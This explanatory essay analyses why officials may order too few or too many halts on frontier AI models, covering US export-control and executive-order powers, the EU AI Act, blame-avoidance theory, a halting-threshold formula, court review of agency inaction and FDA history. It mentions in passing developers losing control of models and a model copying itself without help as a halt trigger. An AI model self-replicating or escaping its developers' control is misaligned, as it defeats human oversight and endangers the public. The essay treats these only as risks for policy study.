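# Why Officials May Not Order a Halt on Frontier AI: Blame, Incentives and Industry Pressure

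## What a halt is and who could order one

A halt on frontier AI is a government order to stop training, releasing or using one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, either for a set time or until the developer meets certain conditions. Frontier models are whichever ones lead the field at a given time. In 2026 these are mostly models from the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments consider halts because such models could help people mount cyberattacks or build weapons, and because developers could lose control of them.

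Ordering a halt is awkward for an official because the losses are immediate and the people affected can identify them, while the benefit, if any, is harm that nobody observes because the halt prevented it. Even an official who was right to halt a model has no visible result to show for it. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline.

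### Training, release and use

Training a frontier model usually takes weeks or months of computation in large data centers, and a government could halt the work at this stage, before the model exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to do this, including kill-switches in the chips, limits on the connections between chips, and measurable abilities that would trigger a stop to development, such as a model copying itself without help. A halt during training mostly hurts the developer, whose hardware sits idle while rivals gain ground, because the public has not yet seen the model it would lose.

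Stopping release is different because by then the model works and people are waiting for it. The developer loses sales, and so do businesses that had planned around the new model. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues flag this risk for companies that rely on frontier models without building them in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Maldonado (2026) points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that attackers and defenders search for software flaws with the same techniques, so holding back a model that is good at finding them also slows the people who would fix them.

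Withdrawing a model already in use harms its users first. Hospitals, companies and researchers were using Anthropic's Fable 5 when it was withdrawn without warning in June. Maldonado also expects that, over time, buyers who have seen a model withdrawn will split their work among several vendors, set up backups and hesitate before building the best American models into anything critical. Withdrawal works only on models that a company runs on its own servers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and nobody can recall them from the people who have downloaded them. The last good chance to halt one of these "open-weight" models is therefore just before its release.

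The later a halt comes, the more people feel it and the more easily they can tell who ordered it. Nearly all the powers officials hold today apply to the later stages, release and use, and their power over training is weak.

### Who holds which power in December 2026

No US statute gives anyone a general power to halt frontier AI. Federal officials rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes and on a formally voluntary arrangement.

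The most forceful tool belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security controls what US companies may send abroad. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains, the bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under a separate rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Together, these powers let Commerce forbid a company to serve foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States. A company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign then has to cut off everyone, which is how a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported in War on the Rocks, led to a worldwide shutdown in June.

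It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but someone using a hosted model sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can question a model at great length and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though an engineer can work back from it to the source code, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to trigger the rule before. Commerce also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but applied it to all foreign nationals.

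Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face, since some of a model's outputs might themselves count as controlled technology. He too doubts that remote use is an export, and notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under the controls. A firm called Legion Legaltech sued over the June order within two weeks. Because the power is so uncertain, a judge may later find an official's order unlawful, and the official will have caused the losses without having had the authority to issue it.

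The executive branch's other tool is its review process. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, after calling off the signing of an earlier version in May. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Hayes and colleagues describe the 30 days as coming before public release. Under the order's wording, they come before release to the trusted partners, so ordinary customers could wait much longer.

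All of this is optional. Section 3(c) explicitly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Within a week, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

Practice soon diverged from the text. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. GPT-5.6 got the go-ahead for a broad launch in July. That month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was choosing which companies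 could use new frontier models early, which developers had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases.

The administration finalized its framework in August without publishing it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework covers the top US developers' products but leaves out open-weight models, which no later order could recall. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In August, five senators wrote to the administration to ask what standards it applies when it restricts a model (Spencer Fane, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*).

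Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, calls the result a licensing regime "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He used the same label in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), which described a "de facto" licensing system whose rules nobody outside could read. The Center is a progressive think tank critical of this administration, so its view should be discounted somewhat. But the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) gave much the same description in December, writing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the current approach. The label seems fair, since OpenAI had planned an open launch, the government asked it to wait, and it waited until the government approved. Such a request also exposes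 the official less than an order would, because the company formally makes the choice.

In the EU, the European Commission is the sole enforcer of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to use these powers from August 2, 2026. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act covers models placed on the EU market, but that its reach over models still in development, or used only inside the company, is less certain. The Commission can therefore act to have a model removed from the EU market, but it is unclear whether it could stop a training run in California.

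CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that American states have kept passing AI laws despite the federal government's preference for light regulation. California's SB 53 shows that such a law can fall far short of a power to order a halt. It requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but they must report a loss of control over a model, for example, only if it causes death or injury. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the office cannot even require a follow-up report, let alone shut anything down.

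Company executives can stop their own training, release or service at any time, without a statute or a hearing, but they cannot stop a competitor. In the United States, they are also the only people with a clear power to stop training. Executives do sometimes hold back a release. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and at first gave it only to selected partners. According to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026), that limited release helped inspire the earlier executive order, which Trump backed away from before signing the June order.

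### Two ways to be wrong

An official with any of these powers can make two kinds of error. One is an unneeded halt, as when a head teacher closes the school for a snowstorm that never comes, and parents lose a day's work although no child was in danger. The other is a missed halt, as when a fairground manager hears a ride grinding but keeps it running, and it fails.

The school closure is easier to judge than a halt on an AI model, because everyone can see by evening whether the bad weather came. If nothing bad happens after a halt, the halt may have worked or there may never have been any danger, and the outcome looks the same from outside either way.

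A halt can be the right decision even if it turns out to have been unneeded. Suppose a halt costs society an amount C, guards against a harm that would cost H, and is certain to work. The halt is then worth ordering whenever the probability of harm is greater than C divided by H. That ratio is one way to set a halting threshold, the probability above which a decision-maker orders a halt. With invented numbers, a halt that costs $1 billion and guards against a $50 billion disaster is worth ordering at any probability above 2 percent. An official who orders such halts whenever the probability is 5 percent makes the correct decision every time, yet in 19 cases out of 20 no disaster was coming. It will be hard to persuade the people who paid for those halts that they were justified.

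Officials may weigh blame as well as harm. The blame asymmetry is the gap between the blame an official expects for ordering a halt and for not ordering one, relative to the harm each does. If blame tracked harm exactly, weighing it would not change the threshold for ordering a halt. Four terms describe ways blame can fail to track harm.

- **Omission bias** (or inaction bias) is the tendency to judge harm that someone causes by acting as worse than equal harm that someone causes by not acting.
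- **Action bias** pulls the other way. It is the tendency to act when doing nothing would serve as well or better, often because other people expect action.
- **Blame avoidance** means choosing policies to limit the blame one expects, in place of those that would do the most good. Unlike the two biases it can be quite deliberate.
- **Regulatory capture** is a regulator's steady tilt toward the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public's.

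Whether these forces lead an official to block a product or allow it depends partly on what happens if the official does nothing. Under an approval gate, a product such as a new medicine stays off the market until an official approves it, so doing nothing blocks it. A stop order takes away something people already have, as when a regulator pulls a medicine from pharmacies, so the product stays available unless an official acts. The same timid official might therefore hold back too many products at the gate and recall too few afterwards.

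The American powers over AI blur the line between a gate and a stop order. The June letter to Anthropic was legally a license requirement, which is a gate, but Commerce applied it to models that customers were already using, so it worked as a stop order. The text of the review process contains no gate, but the process has acted like one since June.

There are three main views of how officials will use such powers. Some people expect too few halts, because officials will be blamed for the visible losses from a halt and get no credit for the harm it averts. Others expect too many, because a catastrophe would end an official's career, while people who would have benefited from a halted model won't know to complain. A third group thinks officials' fears matter less than the wishes of the industry, which will largely determine whether halts happen because frontier developers have money, expertise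 and access to politicians.

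## The view that officials will halt too little

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians who expect this reaction keep awkward questions off the agenda, pass decisions to somebody else, find a scapegoat or join whichever side is winning. They even give up discretion that could earn them credit. An official who behaved this way would leave the power to halt a frontier AI model unused, or prefer not to have it.

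Christopher Hood described the same habit at every level of government in *The Blame Game* (2010). He found it in spin, in the way organizations divide up responsibility, and in the standard routines officials follow. An official worried about a model could announce that the matter is under review, refer it to another agency, or wait for a testing procedure to finish. Any customers already using the model would keep using it in the meantime. Hood doesn't think blame is all bad, because it can help establish who was responsible.

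Weaver's argument alone doesn't show whether officials will halt too much or too little. A disaster is also a loss, and voters with a negativity bias should punish officials severely for it. The conclusion that officials will halt too little also requires that people trace the losses from a halt back to the official more reliably than the losses from a missed halt, and there are decent reasons to think they do.

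### Why the blame might be lopsided

A hospital that loses access to a model because of a halt knows within hours what it has lost and which government department was responsible. If the same halt kept criminals from breaking into a bank, neither the bank nor the official ever finds out. If an official doesn't order a halt and the break-in happens, people can first blame the criminals, the developer or the bank's security staff. When a halt causes harm, the official is the obvious person to blame. This difference in blame would be larger if people also show omission bias, a tendency psychologists have looked for in experiments, which means judging harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act.

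The losers from a halt are also few enough to organize. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched. The people a halt protects may number in the millions, but they don't know they are the ones protected and have little reason to spend time defending an official they have never heard of. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people find it so hard to cooperate in defense of an interest they share.

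But Olson's prediction has failed before. In a 2005 review of two books on catastrophe, the law professor Jonathan Wiener pointed to the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Both gave the public the kind of shared benefit that Olson expected nobody to provide. Wiener wrote that either the theory is wrong or special interests were quietly gaining from those laws. He thought that societies cope better with gradual problems, which send signals such as rising prices, and that a sudden catastrophe may come without any signal. AI could cause either kind of problem. A series of small accidents would give people something to organize around, but a very large first accident would not.

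Officials may also halt too little because the drawbacks of a halt appear within hours, while the harm from a missed halt may take years, and by then the official may have left. Suppose an official would take 40 percent of the blame for a disaster that struck while they were in office, but has only a one in four chance of still being there when it strikes. Their expected share of the blame is then 10 percent. This effect is weaker for some AI risks than for slow problems such as climate change, because criminals could misuse a new model within days of its release, when the official who let it through would still be in office. The effect is stronger if the risk is that developers will lose control of a later model built on today's work.

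A halt that works also removes the evidence that would have justified it. This is called the preparedness paradox, in which people see little harm after a precaution and conclude that there was never much danger. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies repaired software that stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Not much broke, and some historians have since described the effort as an overreaction. Similarly, in 2022, long after the Montreal Protocol had reduced the damage to the ozone layer, the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that ozone depletion had never been worth worrying about, since nobody talked about it any more.

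If no harm follows a halt, that does not show the halt was unnecessary. When a halt was certain to work, the absence of harm is no evidence about how great the danger was, and someone who put it at 5 percent beforehand should still put it at 5 percent. An official who refuses to halt is more likely to be judged favorably, because at that level of risk most refusals end without harm and so look like good judgment.

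An official who halts an AI model can sometimes be proved right. The model usually still exists, so testers can keep examining it and might find that it can do what the official feared. A similar model released in another country might also cause that harm. The official is therefore more likely to be vindicated than the programmers who fixed the Y2K bug in 1999, whose repairs removed the fault. But the proof may take months, and by then the people who lost money in the first week will have made up their minds about the halt.

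### How blame moves the threshold

A simple formula can combine these reasons. Let p be the probability of serious harm if the official does nothing. As before, assume that a halt is certain to work, so society's halting threshold for p is C/H, where C is the cost of the halt and H is the cost of the harm.

An official who cares only about blame does a different sum. Count blame in dollars, as the amount of loss that people hold against the official. Let a be the share of C for which people blame the official after a halt, and b the share of H for which they blame the official after a missed halt. Let g be the credit that the official gets for averted harm, as a share of the expected harm pH. Halting then costs the official aC − gpH, and not halting costs bpH on average. The official halts when halting is the cheaper of the two, which works out as

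p > (C/H) × a/(b + g)

The official's threshold is therefore society's threshold multiplied by a/(b + g).

In an invented example, a halt costs $100 billion and the disaster costs $10 trillion, so society should halt if the probability of disaster is above 1 percent. If the official takes 80 percent of the blame for the halt, 10 percent of the blame for a disaster, and credit for 2 percent of the harm averted, the official's threshold is 0.8/0.12 times society's, or about 6.7 percent.

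If a model has a 5 percent chance of causing the disaster, the expected harm is $500 billion, five times the cost of a halt, so society should want the halt. The official expects $80 billion of blame for ordering it. Refusing brings $50 billion of expected blame and $10 billion of lost credit, a total of $60 billion, so the official refuses.

| Illustrative case | a | b | g | Official's threshold |
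|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 6.7% |
| No credit for averted harm | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 8.0% |
| Twice the blame for a missed halt | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 3.6% |
| Heavy blame for a missed halt | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9% |

The official's threshold depends only on the ratio, so it wouldn't change if people doubled both their blame and their credit. In this example, removing credit barely changes the threshold because there was little of it, while doubling the blame for a missed halt nearly halves the threshold. In the bottom row, the official's threshold is below society's 1 percent, so the formula predicts too many halts. The view that officials will halt too little therefore depends on a being larger than b and g together. Studies of whether voters reward prevention provide evidence on part of this claim about how the public assigns blame and credit.

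The formula also leaves out the official's conscience. Suppose the official feels each dollar of loss to society as w dollars of personal loss, on top of any blame. The multiplier becomes (a + w)/(b + g + w). With w at 0.5, the threshold in the example falls from 6.7 to 2.1 percent, and it gets closer to 1 percent as w grows. A moderately conscientious official therefore misses far fewer of the halts that society should want, even if the public's blame is just as lopsided.

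The official also doesn't know p. If expert estimates run from 1 to 10 percent, an official who would rather not halt can cite a respectable estimate below 6.7 percent. Uncertainty can also favor a halt, since a short one allows time to test the model and find out whether p is high.

Blame probably doesn't grow in step with harm, either. An official can lose a job and a reputation only once, so a $10 trillion disaster may bring no more personal blame than a $1 trillion one. If so, b shrinks as the disaster gets bigger, and officials will be least careful about the largest risks. (The same ceiling applies to blame for a very expensive halt.)

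A halt can also create dangers, such as slower repairs to flawed software. Wiener warned in his 2005 review that precautions against one catastrophe may cause another. Any such danger counts toward C and so raises the probability at which a halt is worth ordering.

Society's threshold depends mostly on H, and people disagree about how much weight to give catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their chapter is about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. But if their argument is right, officials should halt at fairly low probabilities of catastrophe even without counting future generations.

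### When nobody would be left to assign blame

In the worst case, failing to order a halt leads to a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the courts, legislatures and newspapers that would have held the official to account, so the official escapes blame. Wiener (2016) calls the neglect of such risks "the tragedy of the uncommons" and attributes it partly to psychology. People judge a risk by how easily they can think of an example, and a catastrophe that has never happened offers none. Their concern also fails to keep pace with the number of possible victims, which he calls "mass numbing". The other cause is "underdeterrence", meaning that the threat of punishment deters nobody if the disaster would also remove whoever does the punishing.

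Societies can escape the tragedy of the commons by learning from experience, but they can't learn from their own extinction. Wiener thought this was the best argument for acting early, better than the argument from uncertainty. He also noticed that experts worry more than the public about extinction risks, whereas the public often worries more about familiar dangers. Officials who take cues from voters will therefore face less demand for a halt than they would from experts.

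In one of the books that Wiener reviewed in 2005, the judge Richard Posner put a deliberately low price of $600 trillion on human extinction, or $50,000 for each of 12 billion people, half of them not yet born. Against that loss, a $100 billion halt is worth ordering at any probability of extinction above about 1 in 6,000. If b in the formula is zero and a and g are unchanged, the official waits until the probability reaches 1 in 150, forty times higher. If the official expects no credit either, fear of blame gives no reason to halt at any probability.

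An official who would die along with everyone else has more at stake than blame. If they believed that a model had a 1 percent chance of killing every person on Earth, concern for their family could outweigh the prospect of a week of bad press. But many officials won't believe such an estimate when there is no past example to point to.

Wiener also saw a danger in arguing from extinction too freely. The lower the probability we consider, the more catastrophes we can imagine, and if the loss is infinite, every one of them justifies any precaution. Officials can't act on all of them, so some refusals that look like neglect will be sensible choices about which risks deserve attention.

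Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that because nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe too large to insure, courts should make developers pay for having created the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals it. The equivalent for officials would be to judge them on the risks they accepted, without waiting for a disaster.

### Suing over a halt and suing over a refusal

American law adds to the imbalance. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people harmed by a federal agency's action can usually ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. But courts presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The U.S. Supreme Court established this rule in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections that it had never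 approved for that purpose. The agency refused. An appeals court ordered it to carry out its duties, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

Justice Rehnquist reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a judge where to spend its resources. He added that an agency that refuses to act usually isn't coercing anyone or taking anyone's property, whereas one that acts gives a court something definite to examine. He also compared a refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which courts have long left to the executive branch. This reasoning is sensible for a regulator choosing among thousands of small violations, but it fits less well where a single refusal could expose millions of people to harm. Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but objected to the presumption against review, which he considered at odds with the rule of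 law. He would have let courts review refusals while deferring to agencies that showed no sign of abusing their discretion.

The presumption does not hold if Congress has told the agency when to act. The Court's example was a labor statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue over a union election after finding probable cause of a violation. The Court left open whether the presumption would hold if an agency refused to act only because it believed it had no jurisdiction, or adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abdication. Justice Brennan added refusals to enforce a regulation still in effect, refusals that violate constitutional rights, and refusals in return for a bribe. *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* (Sunstein, 1985) also gives several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to act.

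These exceptions can be hard to use. A Justice Department brief describes a challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action. The appeals court dismissed the challenge under *Chaney* because it found no sufficient standard in the Atomic Energy Act or the commission's own regulations. No US statute specifies when an official must halt an AI model, so a lawsuit to force a halt would probably fail too. Congress could change this by writing clear conditions that trigger enforcement, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* (2020).

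People who lose from a halt have more grounds to sue, and a company sued over the June order within two weeks. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce some protection by exempting its export-control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Those cases are harder to win, but an official who orders a halt may still have to defend it in court, which almost certainly wouldn't happen if the official had declined to order one.

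If a law required an official to approve each frontier model against stated criteria, a court could probably review a decision to let one through. In *Chaney*, the Court distinguished an earlier case about a highway through a Memphis park because the government had approved that highway under a statute with clear guidelines. Approving a model would be the same kind of action.

### What a halt would visibly cost

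An official who ordered a halt would have to answer for losses that look enormous, because AI investment is enormous. Furman puts US spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports that the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Relative to the economy, that is larger than the booms in railroads, highways or telecommunications.

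The effect on US output is far smaller. Furman estimates, using the Federal Reserve's simulation of the American economy, that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He assumes that 75 percent of the extra investment is spent on imports, which add nothing to American output. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found, from the national accounts, that AI investment contributes much less to growth than its size suggests. Including the stock market boom, which has made shareholders richer and readier to spend, raises Furman's estimate to about 0.6 percent. His figures imply a GDP of about $34 trillion, so the buildout alone adds roughly $100 billion a year, or roughly $200 billion with the stock market boom included.

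Neither figure measures the cost of a short halt. Construction would continue if customers lost one model for a month, and those customers could switch to a rival. One month's share of the full $200 billion is about $17 billion, and a halt on a single model would put only part of that at risk. Furman is also measuring the effect of extra spending in an economy already at full employment. The AI boom has pushed up interest rates and held back investment in areas such as housing, so if AI spending fell, some of that investment would recover.

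Furman's estimates leave out what people gain from using the models, which they would lose under a halt on use. That loss still seems modest for the country as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effects on productivity and jobs appear small so far. But a hospital that had rebuilt its work around one model could lose a great deal, and reporters could easily find its managers.

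A short halt would most likely become expensive through share prices. About half of Furman's 0.6 percent comes from the stock market, and investors might take one halt as a sign of more to come. He also simulated the end of the whole boom, with data center investment falling back and the AI stock gains disappearing. Growth dropped by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point the year after, far short of a recession. Furman cautions that this is one simulation, but the scenario is much more drastic than a temporary halt on one company's model.

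Opponents of a halt will have more alarming numbers to quote. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Furman's calculation that, excluding investment in data centers and information technology, the US economy barely grew in the first half of 2025. People have also said that AI is keeping the country out of recession. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thinks they could mean either the investment itself or the spending by people whose shares have gone up. The 0.1 percent figure comes from subtracting one category of spending from the total, without allowing for the imports that would have disappeared with it or the other investment that lower interest rates would have encouraged. An official accused of risking a recession over one model would have to explain all this on the day of the halt, to people who had just lost money.

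## The view that officials will halt too much

Some people expect officials to halt frontier AI too readily, because officials are more likely to be blamed for allowing a harmful product than for holding back a good one. Reporters can find the people a harmful product hurt, and Congress can ask who allowed it. But hardly anyone finds out that a product held back would have helped them. A patient who dies of a disease that a delayed drug would have cured looks like any other patient who died of it. An official who notices this will tend to hold products back.

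In terms of the threshold formula, they claim that b is large and a is small, so a/(b + g) falls below one. Suppose again that a halt costs $100 billion and the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so society should halt when the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. This time the official is blamed for only 10 percent of the cost of a halt (a) but 80 percent of the harm from a disaster (b), and still gets credit for 2 percent of the harm averted (g). The official's threshold falls to about 0.12 percent. If a model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing the disaster, the expected harm is $50 billion, half the cost of a halt, so society should not halt it. But the official expects $10 billion of blame for halting and $41 billion of blame and lost credit for refusing, and so orders the halt.

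### How the FDA learned to be careful

The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines for sale. Until 1962 a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, never went on sale in the US because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, thought its maker had tested it too little. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, doctors had still received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and ten American babies had deformities as a result. Congress responded with the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove through controlled trials that a drug worked.

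Officials do sometimes get credit for averting harm. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey of the FDA a medal for refusing to approve thalidomide, but she got it because other countries had sold the drug and people could see the birth defects it caused there.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that congressional hearings criticizing the agency's approvals had been too frequent to count, while the agency could not find one in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Schmidt had an interest in fewer hostile hearings, and the drug industry liked the argument too, but other officials also behaved as if they felt the pressure. Seidman quotes one who said the agency's real purpose in seeking outside advice was "broadening responsibility", which is blame avoidance in Hood's sense.

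The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gave a fuller explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The FDA can make large companies obey because doctors, scientists, politicians and patients believe that it is competent and protects them. Approving a harmful drug damages that belief, and the agency can't undo an approval without drawing attention to its mistake. In Carpenter's account, caution therefore protects the agency's authority as well as its officials' careers.

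Concern for reputation can also make regulators move faster. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters and accused it of letting patients die, and the agency later widened access to experimental drugs. The victims of delay are invisible only if they don't know what they are missing, and these patients knew what disease they had and which drugs they were waiting for.

### What the caution cost

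In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the cost of the 1962 amendments. He counted an average of 42 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To test whether the amendments had saved people from buying useless drugs, he compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. If doctors had been overestimating new drugs, demand should have dropped as they learned more. It hardly did, even before 1962, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent.

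Peltzman estimated the benefit to consumers at roughly $100 million a year. He estimated the losses at $300 million to $400 million a year from the reduced flow of drugs and information, plus $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million.

Peltzman was more tentative about safety. By the libertarian magazine Reason's (1973) summary of his figures, delaying a major advance such as streptomycin for tuberculosis would cost about $1 billion, while two more years of testing that prevented a typical drug disaster would save about $100 million. He thought such a delay was at least as likely as the prevented disaster. If the two are equally likely, an official who cares only about avoiding blame and expects no credit will still choose the delay whenever b is more than ten times a.

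The FDA disputed these estimates before a Senate subcommittee in 1973. Its witnesses pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and the number of really important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline in his model, and later replied that the agency's judgment of which drugs were important was highly subjective. Innovation also slowed in Britain during the 1960s, though less sharply, so the amendments probably explain only part of the American decline.

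Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans couldn't get. Peltzman was reluctant because he was not a pharmacologist, but he mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol, one of the few concrete examples of excessive caution, became a fairly good example of why caution is useful. It turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later.

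The pharmacologist William Wardell made a stronger case because he examined the drugs individually. He compared what doctors could prescribe in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that Americans had lost more from waiting than they had gained in safety. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau appeared beside Wardell at a Senate hearing and retracted the agency's earlier denials. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, but its staff blamed this on one reviewer, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. That reviewer would probably have been just as strict without fear of blame, so not all of the drug lag is evidence for this view.

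In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that consumers gained between $5 billion and $19 billion from the change, which suggests the agency had been too slow. But Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

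### Is the standard too strict?

Peltzman asked whether the whole system was worth having, while Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how strong the evidence for a drug should be. By convention, a trial must give a useless drug no more than a 2.5 percent chance of passing. A stricter test lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more good ones. The three researchers looked for the error rate that would do patients the least harm overall, given how much each kind of mistake hurts people with a particular disease.

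To measure the harm of rejecting a good drug, they used the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability among Americans who had it in 2010. For the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects, they used the average harm from medical treatment. On a scale where death counts as 1, that came to 0.07. If the drug has an even chance of working, the rule for approving it is

z > d/2 − ln(R)/d

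Here z is the trial's result, measured in standard errors, and d is the average result a working drug would produce. R is the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, R is about 10 and d is about 2.8, so the pass mark is about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96. For prostate cancer, R is about 0.7 and d is about 4.3, so the pass mark is about 2.25, which is stricter than the convention.

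A working paper from 2015, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, gives results for 25 leading causes of death, including these:

| Disease | Severity | Best rate of passing useless drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Leukemia | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5 percent threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

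This fits poorly with a simple theory that officials act out of fear, which predicts that they would be too strict everywhere. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the usual error rates to other industries, especially manufacturing, so the mismatch may come more from habit than from fear. On the other hand, the FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug would pass two independent trials only about 0.06 percent of the time, which is stricter than the best rate for any disease on the list.

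The exact figures are not very reliable. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60 percent chance of working instead of 50, the best error rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. The model also assumes the same side effects for every drug. It still seems clear that the right amount of caution depends on what people lose by waiting, and that a single standard will be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

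### Ten days without a vaccine

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that Americans stop using Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Out of about 6.8 million people vaccinated, six women had developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot, and one of them had died. The agencies lifted the pause on April 23. By then they had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million recipients.

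Critics saw the pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine as a clear example of an unnecessary halt, because Covid was killing hundreds of Americans a day and the clots affected roughly two recipients in a million. They also worried that it would frighten people away from vaccines in general. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe dropped from 52 to 37 percent, although confidence in the other two vaccines held up. Total vaccinations peaked at more than 3 million a day around the time of the pause and then fell. But the most eager people had already had their shots by then, and Johnson & Johnson supplied only a small share of all doses, so the pause can't have caused the whole decline.

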